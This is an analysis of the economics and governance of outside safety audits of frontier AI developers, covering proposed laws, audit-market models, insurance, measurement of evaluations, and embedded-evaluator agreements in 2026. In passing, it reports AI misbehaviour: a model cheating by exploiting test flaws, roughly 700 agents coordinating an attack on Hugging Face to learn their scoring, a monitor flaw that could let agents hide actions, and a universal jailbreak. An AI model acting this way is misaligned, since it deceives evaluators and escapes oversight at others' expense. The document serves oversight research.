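A developer that breaks these rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Breaking one rule for a year could cost up to $365 million. At that maximum, a 5% chance of paying would be enough to make the developer in the example buy the deep audit.

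Developers write the framework that the yearly audit checks, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and IVOs would judge whether very large developers' frameworks were adequate, but developers in the smaller tier would only have to meet the minimum requirements. The department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model that needed less computing power could fall outside the law.

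Developers would choose and pay their examiners in both tiers. The bill bans fees that depend on the yearly audit's result, though an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being rehired. IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they had committed wilful misconduct. The main financial threat to a careless IVO would be losing its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified proved inadequately safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This rule works somewhat like a vigilant incentive.

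The duty to hire an IVO would begin no earlier than one year after the government licensed the first IVO with capacity to take on work. A shortage of qualified evaluators could therefore postpone it indefinitely. The bill would also require a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs had enough capacity. A funder could use this report to decide where to expand.

### Legal benefits for developers that opt in

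California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by an accredited private organisation. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill failed in 2026 and that Virginia has asked a state commission to study independent verification organisations (IVOs).

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) offers developers a much weaker benefit. It creates a pilot programme with at most five IVOs, running from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031. If a private party sues a developer for personal injury or property damage, the developer may present as evidence that its model passed an IVO's checks, but only if the case concerns a risk that the IVO checked. It can't use this evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. It loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed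 to make a required correction.

The evidence might persuade a court to award less, but this isn't guaranteed. If it reduced the example developer's expected claims after a deep audit by a quarter, it would be worth $2 million to the developer. The pilot is therefore more likely to attract companies that already wanted a certificate, or that need only a light check, than to persuade a reluctant frontier developer to open its systems.

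The legislature passed two versions in 2026, so the dates are easy to get wrong. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) set up a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030, and the later act replaced it. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) calls the two "substantially similar", but one difference could affect the depth of audits. The first version required the state and each IVO to make an agreement setting minimum auditing standards. In the final version, each IVO sets its own standards, although the state must approve the IVO and can later remove it.

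The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then the state should know how many companies have joined, but serious harm is probably too rare for it to learn whether verification made their models safer.

### When buyers decide whether a law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to judge whether its audit requirement applies to them. In *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce*, a statement by the head of the agency that enforces the law, Mayuga (2025) explains that employers may not use an automated tool for employment decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so an employer can decide that its own tool plays too small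 a part to count.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used the kind of hiring tools it covers, and others may have decided that it did not cover theirs. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider could not tell these employers from those that ignored the law.

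Later official findings suggest that some employers did break the law. The state comptroller's December 2025 audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city flagged one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

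If all 17 were real violations and included the one the city found, the city caught about 6% of them. At that rate, a fine would have to be 17 times the cost of complying to deter an employer that cared only about money. The law's fines are between $500 and $1,500 for a repeated violation, though they can accumulate daily.

The audits that employers did buy also varied in quality. Drawing on their experience of doing these audits, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) report in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that regulations give little guidance on how to carry one out, which risks inconsistent quality. They want auditors to work from public criteria and publish at least some results. Several of the researchers work for BABL AI, which would probably benefit from clearer standards.

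Frontier developers are easier to monitor than New York employers because there are few of them and regulators already know which models they sell. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds are also harder to dispute than a test of how much a tool influences a decision. The EU Code's exceptions are closer to the New York case, because the developer first judges whether its model is similar enough to an earlier one. An analyst should therefore count the exceptions claimed as well as the audits completed.

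### Who keeps buying when audits become optional

British private companies went through the opposite change in 2004, when the UK raised the turnover limit below which small companies could go without an audit of their accounts from £1 million to £5.6 million. Many companies that had been legally required to buy audits could stop.

Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, studied companies whose audits were no longer compulsory. Credit ratings rose for companies that kept buying audits, although they were getting the same assurance as before, and fell for those that stopped. Lennox and Pittman conclude that the choice itself revealed something about credit risk that had been hidden when audits were compulsory.

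Suppose, for illustration, that half of companies have a 2% chance of defaulting and the other half 6%. If every company must have an audit and lenders have no other way to tell the two groups apart, lenders treat each company as a 4% risk. If audits become voluntary and only the safer companies keep them, lenders can tell that audited companies are 2% risks and the rest are 6% risks. The safer companies' ratings rise even though their audits haven't changed.

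A law that made every frontier developer buy the same audit could therefore remove part of the revenue that voluntary buyers now earn from being trusted. It would still increase the total number of audits if some developers had bought none. A developer that already pays for thorough audits might support a modest legal minimum, because it could still distinguish itself by exceeding it. It might oppose a strict requirement that brought its rivals up to the same level.

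In the British study, expert readers could easily see and interpret a company's choice to have its accounts audited. Credit rating agencies noticed which companies had audited accounts, and lenders had their own money at risk. Audits of accounts also follow common standards, so readers had little need to ask how thorough each one was. Customers of AI developers do not yet have comparable expertise or common audit standards. The study is therefore good evidence that voluntary audits can carry a signal, but weaker evidence that this signal would be valuable for frontier AI.

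### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Local Law 144 regulates the employers that use hiring tools, not the companies that develop them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating only the later company in the supply chain can make the final product less safe.

In the model, a regulator first announces minimum safety levels. A developer then builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses its safety and performance. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the AI model for hospitals, can improve both before selling the product. The developer and the specialist share the revenue.

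A simplified version with invented numbers, in which two companies invest only in safety, shows how this works. Each unit of safety adds $4 million to revenue, which the companies split equally, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*² million dollars. Without regulation, each company adds one unit, because any more would cost it more than the $2 million per unit it earns. The two units together earn each company $4 million, and its own unit costs $1 million, so each makes a profit of $3 million.

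Suppose the law requires specialists to sell products with at least 1.8 units of safety. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must add all 1.8 itself. That costs the specialist $3.24 million out of its $3.6 million share, so it stays in business. The developer gets $3.6 million without spending anything on safety, more than the $3 million it made before. The product's safety falls from 2 units to 1.8.

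| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit, $ million | Specialist's profit, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must add 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Developer must add 2 and product must reach 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In this example, any safety requirement on the product between 1.5 and 2 units makes it less safe than it would be without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement has this effect whenever two conditions hold: costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. A minimum that applies only to the developer doesn't have this effect.

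When the law sets well-chosen minimums for both companies, as in the last row, safety doubles and both make more money. Each would prefer to do less while the other does more, but the law prevents this. A developer could therefore support a safety rule that applies to both itself and its business customers.

The same could happen with audits. If a law required hospitals and banks to test their AI products but required nothing of developers, the developers might leave more of the testing to them. How much they could leave depends on how far customers' work can replace their own. A hospital can test whether an AI model gives bad medical advice, but it can't secure the developer's copy of the model weights or inspect internal systems it never sees. The theoretical model also assumes strict penalties. Weak enforcement like New York's would be less likely to make developers cut back, because they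 could not count on their customers to do the testing instead.

### Visible compliance without less harm

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, analyse a different failure, in which an AI vendor meets every visible requirement but does too little to prevent harm. The vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how hard to work to reduce harm. A customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. A regulator can punish harm only if there is evidence of it.

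Making the system easier to audit costs the vendor money and makes punishment more likely, so the vendor does only as much as customers or the law require. Customers who can't easily switch to another vendor have little use for evidence of harm, so they monitor less. With less evidence, the vendor expects fewer penalties and does less to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance.

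Away from the limit at which no harm remains, the vendor's effort to reduce harm is

*e* = (*P*/*k*) × (*H* + Δ)

where *P* is the size of the penalty and *k* sets the cost of reducing harm. *H* measures how strongly evidence from the vendor's own systems and the customer's monitoring exposes it to punishment, and Δ is the additional exposure from independent audits that the vendor cannot block.

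In one worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and reducing it to zero would be best for society.

| Situation | Customer's monitoring | Vendor's effort | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audits | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

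The last row combines two reforms, but the audits alone would reduce harm to zero. By the same formula, this happens once Δ reaches about 0.42, however hard it is to switch, and the example sets Δ at 1. If the model is right, a legislator with limited time should therefore start with audit rights.

Visible requirements can still reduce harm in this model. If required auditability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 while switching remained hard, the chance of harm would fall from 37% to about 25%, because greater auditability produces more evidence. The chance of harm would not fall this way if a developer could meet the requirement with documents that revealed nothing. The FRONTIER Act's guarantee of access to records, staff and systems is therefore more important than its requirement to publish a framework.

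Burnat and Davidson also analyse liability for outcomes, which makes a vendor pay for harm even if nobody audited its system. This liability increases the vendor's effort however little evidence the vendor allows, as long as victims can trace the harm to the vendor and the vendor can afford to pay. The paper doesn't test the model on real companies, and it assumes that independent audits are always reliable. A lenient evaluator would add little to Δ, however much access the law gave it.

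### Insurers as buyers of audits

Insurers could avoid part of the leniency problem because they pay when an audit misses something. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of verifiers that developers select, so that insurers risk their own capital on each assessment. LawAI says insurers try to make their customers safer because lower risks let them offer cheaper premiums and win business, and because they keep the savings if risk falls further after they sell a policy. Car insurers, for example, pay for safety training and monitor how people drive.

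An insurer that faced $2 billion in claims from the flaw in our example would save $60 million on average if the developer bought the deep audit instead of the light one. It could pay the extra $22 million for the deep audit itself and still be $38 million better off on average. It would also want an evaluator with a high detection rate, whereas a developer that fears bad publicity may want one with a low rate.

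For now, insurers seem more inclined to avoid the risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Google has arranged AI cover for its cloud customers with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* calls such arrangements exceptions. The same article quotes the view that compulsory audits would let insurers write clearer policies. That fits the Partnership on AI's finding that insurers are waiting for the assurance market to develop.

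CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security. They could price the risk but did little to reduce it. Cyber insurance is probably the best precedent for AI, and it suggests that a legislator who wants insurers to buy audits should require the audits explicitly.

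Insurers also have very little data on large losses. Suppose ten developers operate for ten years without a catastrophe. The chance of this would be 37% if each developer had a 1% chance of causing one every year, and 90% if the yearly chance were 0.1%. An insurer could therefore hardly tell from that decade which estimate was right, although the higher one would justify a premium ten times as high. Without the millions of accidents that car insurers can learn from, AI insurers would have to rely on small incidents, expert judgement and the audits themselves.

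The largest catastrophes could exceed what any insurer can pay. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the policy covers $1 billion, the insurer gains only 1% of what society would gain from preventing it. Insurers might then pay for audits of common, moderate risks such as data leaks but neglect the dangers that most concern governments. A single flaw in a widely used model could also cause losses for thousands of customers at once, so an insurer could not rely on customers without losses to offset those with them.

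Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters instead, through a compulsory scheme in which developers pay according to their risk. The government could pay much larger claims than a private insurer and lower the price for developers that accept deeper audits. It would still have to estimate the risk from scarce data, and developers would have reason to lobby for low prices. Trout also concedes that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe. For that risk, a developer's payment would have to depend on what evaluators found beforehand, because nobody could collect a claim afterwards.

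## How to measure what developers buy

Testing a prediction that a new law will raise audit demand requires a way to measure that demand. The easiest measure is a count of the outside evaluations that developers mention in their system cards. That count includes only completed and disclosed audits, so it can differ a lot from the number of audits developers would accept.

### Counting evaluations in system cards

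*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 75 public system cards for frontier models. The researchers matched every evaluation cited in the cards to its evaluator and the evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68% were internal.

That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or 2.2 per card, compared with 4.7 internal ones. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, so one evaluator's problems can affect several developers' counts. If an evaluator responsible for 30 of the 166 closed, the total would fall by 18% even if every developer still wanted as many audits as before.

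The outside share also depends on whether researchers classify a test by who designed it or who ran it. Developers often run tests that independent groups designed, so classifying by designer gives a higher outside share.

The funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Some developers fund evaluators that help test their models. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving donated $400 million in 2025, Longview Philanthropy $60 million and Macroscopic $30 million, although these figures cover AI safety as a whole and may count some money twice. The OpenAI Foundation donated nothing that year but expected to give $250 million in 2026. If some of that money reached evaluators, the number of outside evaluations could rise because a foundation tied to a developer had paid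 for more staff.

A record of evaluators' funding should cover investments as well as grants. Epoch AI, which tests models' mathematical abilities, invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. The record also needs a date, because funding policies can change. Barnes once described METR as open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, within limits, but it now refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers.

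### What outside evaluations cover

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments up to January 2026, relying on their own experience and expertise where they had no published sources. Evaluators with non-public access mainly tested models' capabilities and, increasingly, how models tended to behave. Most of this work concerned biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, or deception. The researchers knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

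Participation varied by developer. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with evaluators, and Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessors without naming them. Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before release. Participation can change quickly, as it did when Meta took part in METR's risk assessment a few months later.

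Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Some also had very low query limits. If a test needs 100,000 queries and the developer allows 10,000 a day, an evaluator with five days can finish only half. Developers sometimes updated a model during the test, which invalidated earlier results.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that, as late as September 2026, most third-party evaluations had not included access to developers' live internal systems. Most of the evaluations that a count would include are therefore weak evidence about how a developer uses its own models.

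### How deep the access goes

Charnock and colleagues describe access along three dimensions: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how much time the evaluator has. Their three access levels (ALs) combine these dimensions. The ALs differ from the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
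|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and answers, the model's written reasoning, and versions with fewer safeguards | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also the probabilities behind the model's words, and retraining on the evaluator's data | Also test methods and detailed settings | At least 20 business days |
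| AL3 | Also the model's full internal workings, and retraining with the evaluator's own objectives | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4, which by itself would put that engagement below AL1. The engagement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also fall short of AL1. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. Outside evaluators had also not tried AL3's full access to a model's workings by then on any closed model, meaning one whose weights are not public.

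The three dimensions can't fully replace one another. An evaluator who can only query the model may never find a hidden backdoor, even with full documentation. One with full access may not have time to use it in a week. An analyst should record each dimension separately, because an average could make a week of deep access look the same as a month of shallow access.

Charnock and colleagues worked from public information, so actual access may have been better or worse than they could tell.

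### What developers use evaluators for

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways its members use or consider using outsiders:

- **Confirmation.** The outsider checks the developer's own work by repeating tests, reviewing its methods or judging whether the evidence supports its conclusions.
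- **Robustness.** The outsider applies its own methods, or attacks the model's safeguards as a criminal might.
- **Supplementation.** The outsider lends the developer skills or staff, for instance by designing a biology test for internal use.

A system card can list supplementation as outside involvement even though nobody independent has judged the developer's claims. Supplementation and confirmation may also respond differently to incentives. A developer that hires its own biologists needs less supplementation, but its customers have just as much reason to want confirmation. If the two are counted together, a fall in one could hide a rise in the other.

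The forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous thresholds, while models near or above them might also benefit from robustness testing. Demand could therefore rise simply because models become more capable. The report does not include how often members use each kind of assessment. It also reflects the developers' view that outside work complements rather than replaces their internal processes.

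### A record for each engagement

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of an evaluation's context. It would identify the auditors and explain what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

One study scored 20 reports published by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and 2025, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes selection and payment. Seven reports specified the auditors' resources. Three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, but these details were mostly about the people whose performance was compared with the model's. The scores measure how much the reports disclosed,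 so a poorly documented evaluation may still have been thorough.

A forecaster can start with six items: scope, access, number of days, who pays, who may publish, and whether the evaluator could delay a release. The table applies them to two METR projects, its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) and the pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Frontier Risk Report |
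|---|---|---|
| Scope | One model, mainly its ability to carry out software and AI research tasks | The abilities, alignment and monitoring of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| Access | The final model and a "railfree" version through queries, raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | The most capable internal models and non-public information about their use |
| Days | Not stated | About a month of testing |
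| Who pays | METR; no fee from OpenAI | METR; no fee from the developers |
| Who may publish | METR, after OpenAI's review and approval | METR, without the developers' approval of the final report, though they controlled the release of their non-public information |
| Could it delay a release? | Not stated | Not tied to a release |

The testing period in the second column, early March to early April, comes from URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's report.

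Because the number of days is missing for GPT-5.6 Sol, an analyst can't tell whether the engagement met AL1's time requirement. METR did disclose that it received access to GPT-5, an earlier model, four weeks before release, or about 20 business days. METR had access throughout that period, but its staff could have worked far fewer hours.

The entry on publication should record both any legal right the developer has to block conclusions and how the developer used it, because a developer might use the same right differently after a worse finding. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR reports that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. Sato, who worked on METR's GPT-5 report, listed the redactions made after a similar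 review, which included details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning.

Even these six items can't show how much an evaluation established. METR tried to estimate how long people take to do the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied. A count based on system cards would record this as one outside evaluation, although some of the evidence came from OpenAI.

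### How the counts can mislead

The data leave out unpublished audits. In METR's pilot, any company could withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part. If six companies had joined and two had withdrawn, readers would have seen the same four names. Because developers can hide bad results, published audits can also look better than the full set of audits. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* can map only what evaluators and funders disclose.

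A simple count also gives a two-day test the same weight as a two-month one. In the system-card study, outside evaluations make up 32% of the total, but their share of the work could be much lower or higher. It would be about 11% if the average outside evaluation took a quarter as much work as an internal one, and about 65% if it took four times as much.

Counts of model evaluations can give a misleading trend. METR lists nine model evaluation reports from 2025 but only two from 2026, up to late September. In 2026, though, it also examined four developers at once for the Frontier Risk Report, began a second such exercise, and reviewed developers' own risk assessments. In one of these reviews, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Counting only model tests would miss that review and make it look as though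 developers wanted much less from METR than the year before.

Some evaluations don't need the developer's consent. METR marks three of the nine reports from 2025 as having no company involvement, and all three concern Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen. These reports reflect what an evaluator chose to supply, so they aren't evidence of developers' demand for audits.

### Separating demand from supply

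Free government testing is harder to interpret, because the developer cooperates but does not pay the testers. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. A universal jailbreak gets around a model's safeguards for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

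OpenAI's cooperation shows that it was willing to spend staff time and risk a bad finding, but not that it would have paid a private evaluator to do the same work. Developers may also value a government's goodwill or its classified expertise, which a private evaluator could not offer. Government tests therefore belong in a separate column.

Compulsory audits also need their own column. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that evaluations currently happen mainly when developers opt in or ask for them. But Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules. Those audits will raise the count even if developers don't want them.

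A shortage of evaluators can make demand look weak. The number of audits completed can't exceed the number developers accept or the number evaluators can carry out. Suppose these limits change over three years as follows.

| Year | Audits developers would accept | Audits evaluators can carry out | Audits that take place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Demand for audits falls by a third in the second year, but the number of audits does not change. In the third year the number rises by 60% because evaluators have hired more staff, although demand is no higher than before.

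Deep audits are probably in short supply. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety. They report that evaluators choose engagements partly by the risk a model poses and partly by what they expect to learn. A developer without an audit may therefore have asked for one and been unable to get it.

The best way to tell a shortage of evaluators from weak demand for audits is to record refusals as well as completed audits. Long waiting lists, rising fees and evaluators turning down work suggest a shortage. Evaluators with idle staff, or developers declining reasonable offers, suggest weak demand. Each evaluator could publish yearly totals of the requests it declined and the offers developers declined, without naming companies.

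A forecast should also specify how deep an audit must be to count. One suitable measure is the share of new frontier models that had an outside evaluation that gave evaluators at least 20 business days and non-public access, and gave the developer no veto over the conclusions. Suppose 20 models come out in a year, of which six clearly meet this standard, nine clearly don't and five have incomplete records. The true share is then between 30% and 55%, so a forecast of 60% would be wrong, but we couldn't yet judge a forecast of 40%.

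## Testing the models against developers' choices in 2026

Before July 2026, most outside evaluations of frontier AI models lasted days or a few weeks. By December, Anthropic had given six outside evaluators desks in its offices, OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators, and six companies had promised to hire outside auditors. Game-theoretic models differ on why developers might take such steps, so these events offer a rough test of those models.

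### From the July break-in to the December deadline

Some outside assessment was already in-depth before July. OpenAI says it had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR had completed its Frontier Risk Report on four developers and its critical review of part of Anthropic's risk report.

In July, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them.

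OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI planned a two-day site visit, then invited them back twice, for two days each time, to answer questions and fill gaps they had noted in their draft reports. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own response to the incident, and it could redact almost any non-public information. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an incident's causes could take weeks or months.

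From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The testing began only ten days after the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI had probably started arranging it before the attack.

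On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. Gyges (2026) quotes the commitment in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and doubts that METR can fulfil the role. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, supported the proposal. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

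Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year per company, about 24 times what METR spent in 2024.

Later in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord is voluntary, and NPR took it as a signal that the government would not regulate for now.

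Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15, after difficult negotiations. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open to compromise. The day before the announcement, METR had published its own proposal, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

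OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, the same week that California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The filing can't have caused all of the agreements, because Transluce had announced its agreement on November 13, but OpenAI may have expected a lawsuit while negotiating.

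In early December, the six companies that had signed the accord each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

### How Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms compare

Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research both involve six evaluators, but they differ in most other ways.

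| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may talk to approved staff, but must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
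| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; what staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Objecting to redactions | METR may object publicly | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Delay | None reported | OpenAI may request one |

The access Anthropic gives also has limits. METR's team can't see customer data or legally privileged information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will share details of its models' architecture only after internal approval, because the evaluators may also work for rivals. For the same reason, METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

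Within their assigned topics, OpenAI's assessors may see as much as METR does at Anthropic, since OpenAI's offer includes source code and training data. But the topics are narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewards), and plans a second assessment, on OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

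Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme overall but argues that it falls short of Altman's September promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

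The rule about conversations with staff could matter a great deal. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem that Apollo can't prove independently, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Readers can infer less from a refusal if OpenAI often refuses to confirm harmless statements too.

Suppose a fifth of the statements Apollo wants to publish would embarrass OpenAI, and OpenAI refuses to confirm 90% of those. If it refuses only 10% of the harmless ones, a refused statement has a 69% chance of being embarrassing. If it refuses 80% of the harmless ones to protect trade secrets, that chance is only 22%, so readers learn almost nothing from a refusal beyond the 20% rate they started with.

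Apollo can at least tell readers what it could not examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI's terms have improved here since the summer, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from their summary of the monitoring exercise.

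Both companies now give auditors more time. Transluce's six weeks are about 30 business days and Apollo's four months are more than 80, both well above the 20-day maximum that Charnock and colleagues knew of in January. If all six members of Apollo's team work full time, they will spend about 500 person-days, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigation.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators weaker rights than it gives METR. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

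### What each model would have forecast in June

The table below gives the forecast each model would have suggested in June 2026, before anyone knew about the attack. Nobody recorded these forecasts at the time, so they are reconstructions.

| Model | Forecast in June | What happened by early December | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private benefit alone | Mostly light audits, unless developers come to expect larger losses | Two developers accepted much deeper assessments after a serious incident | Each wanted to match the other's promise |
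| Hidden effort | Weak demand, because outsiders can't tell hard work from coasting | Demand rose, and evaluators disclosed their staffing and terms | Working on site made effort easier to see |
| Visible effort | No developer accepts a strict evaluator alone, but many accept a common rule | Anthropic committed alone, then six companies signed a common pledge | Anthropic expected the others to follow |
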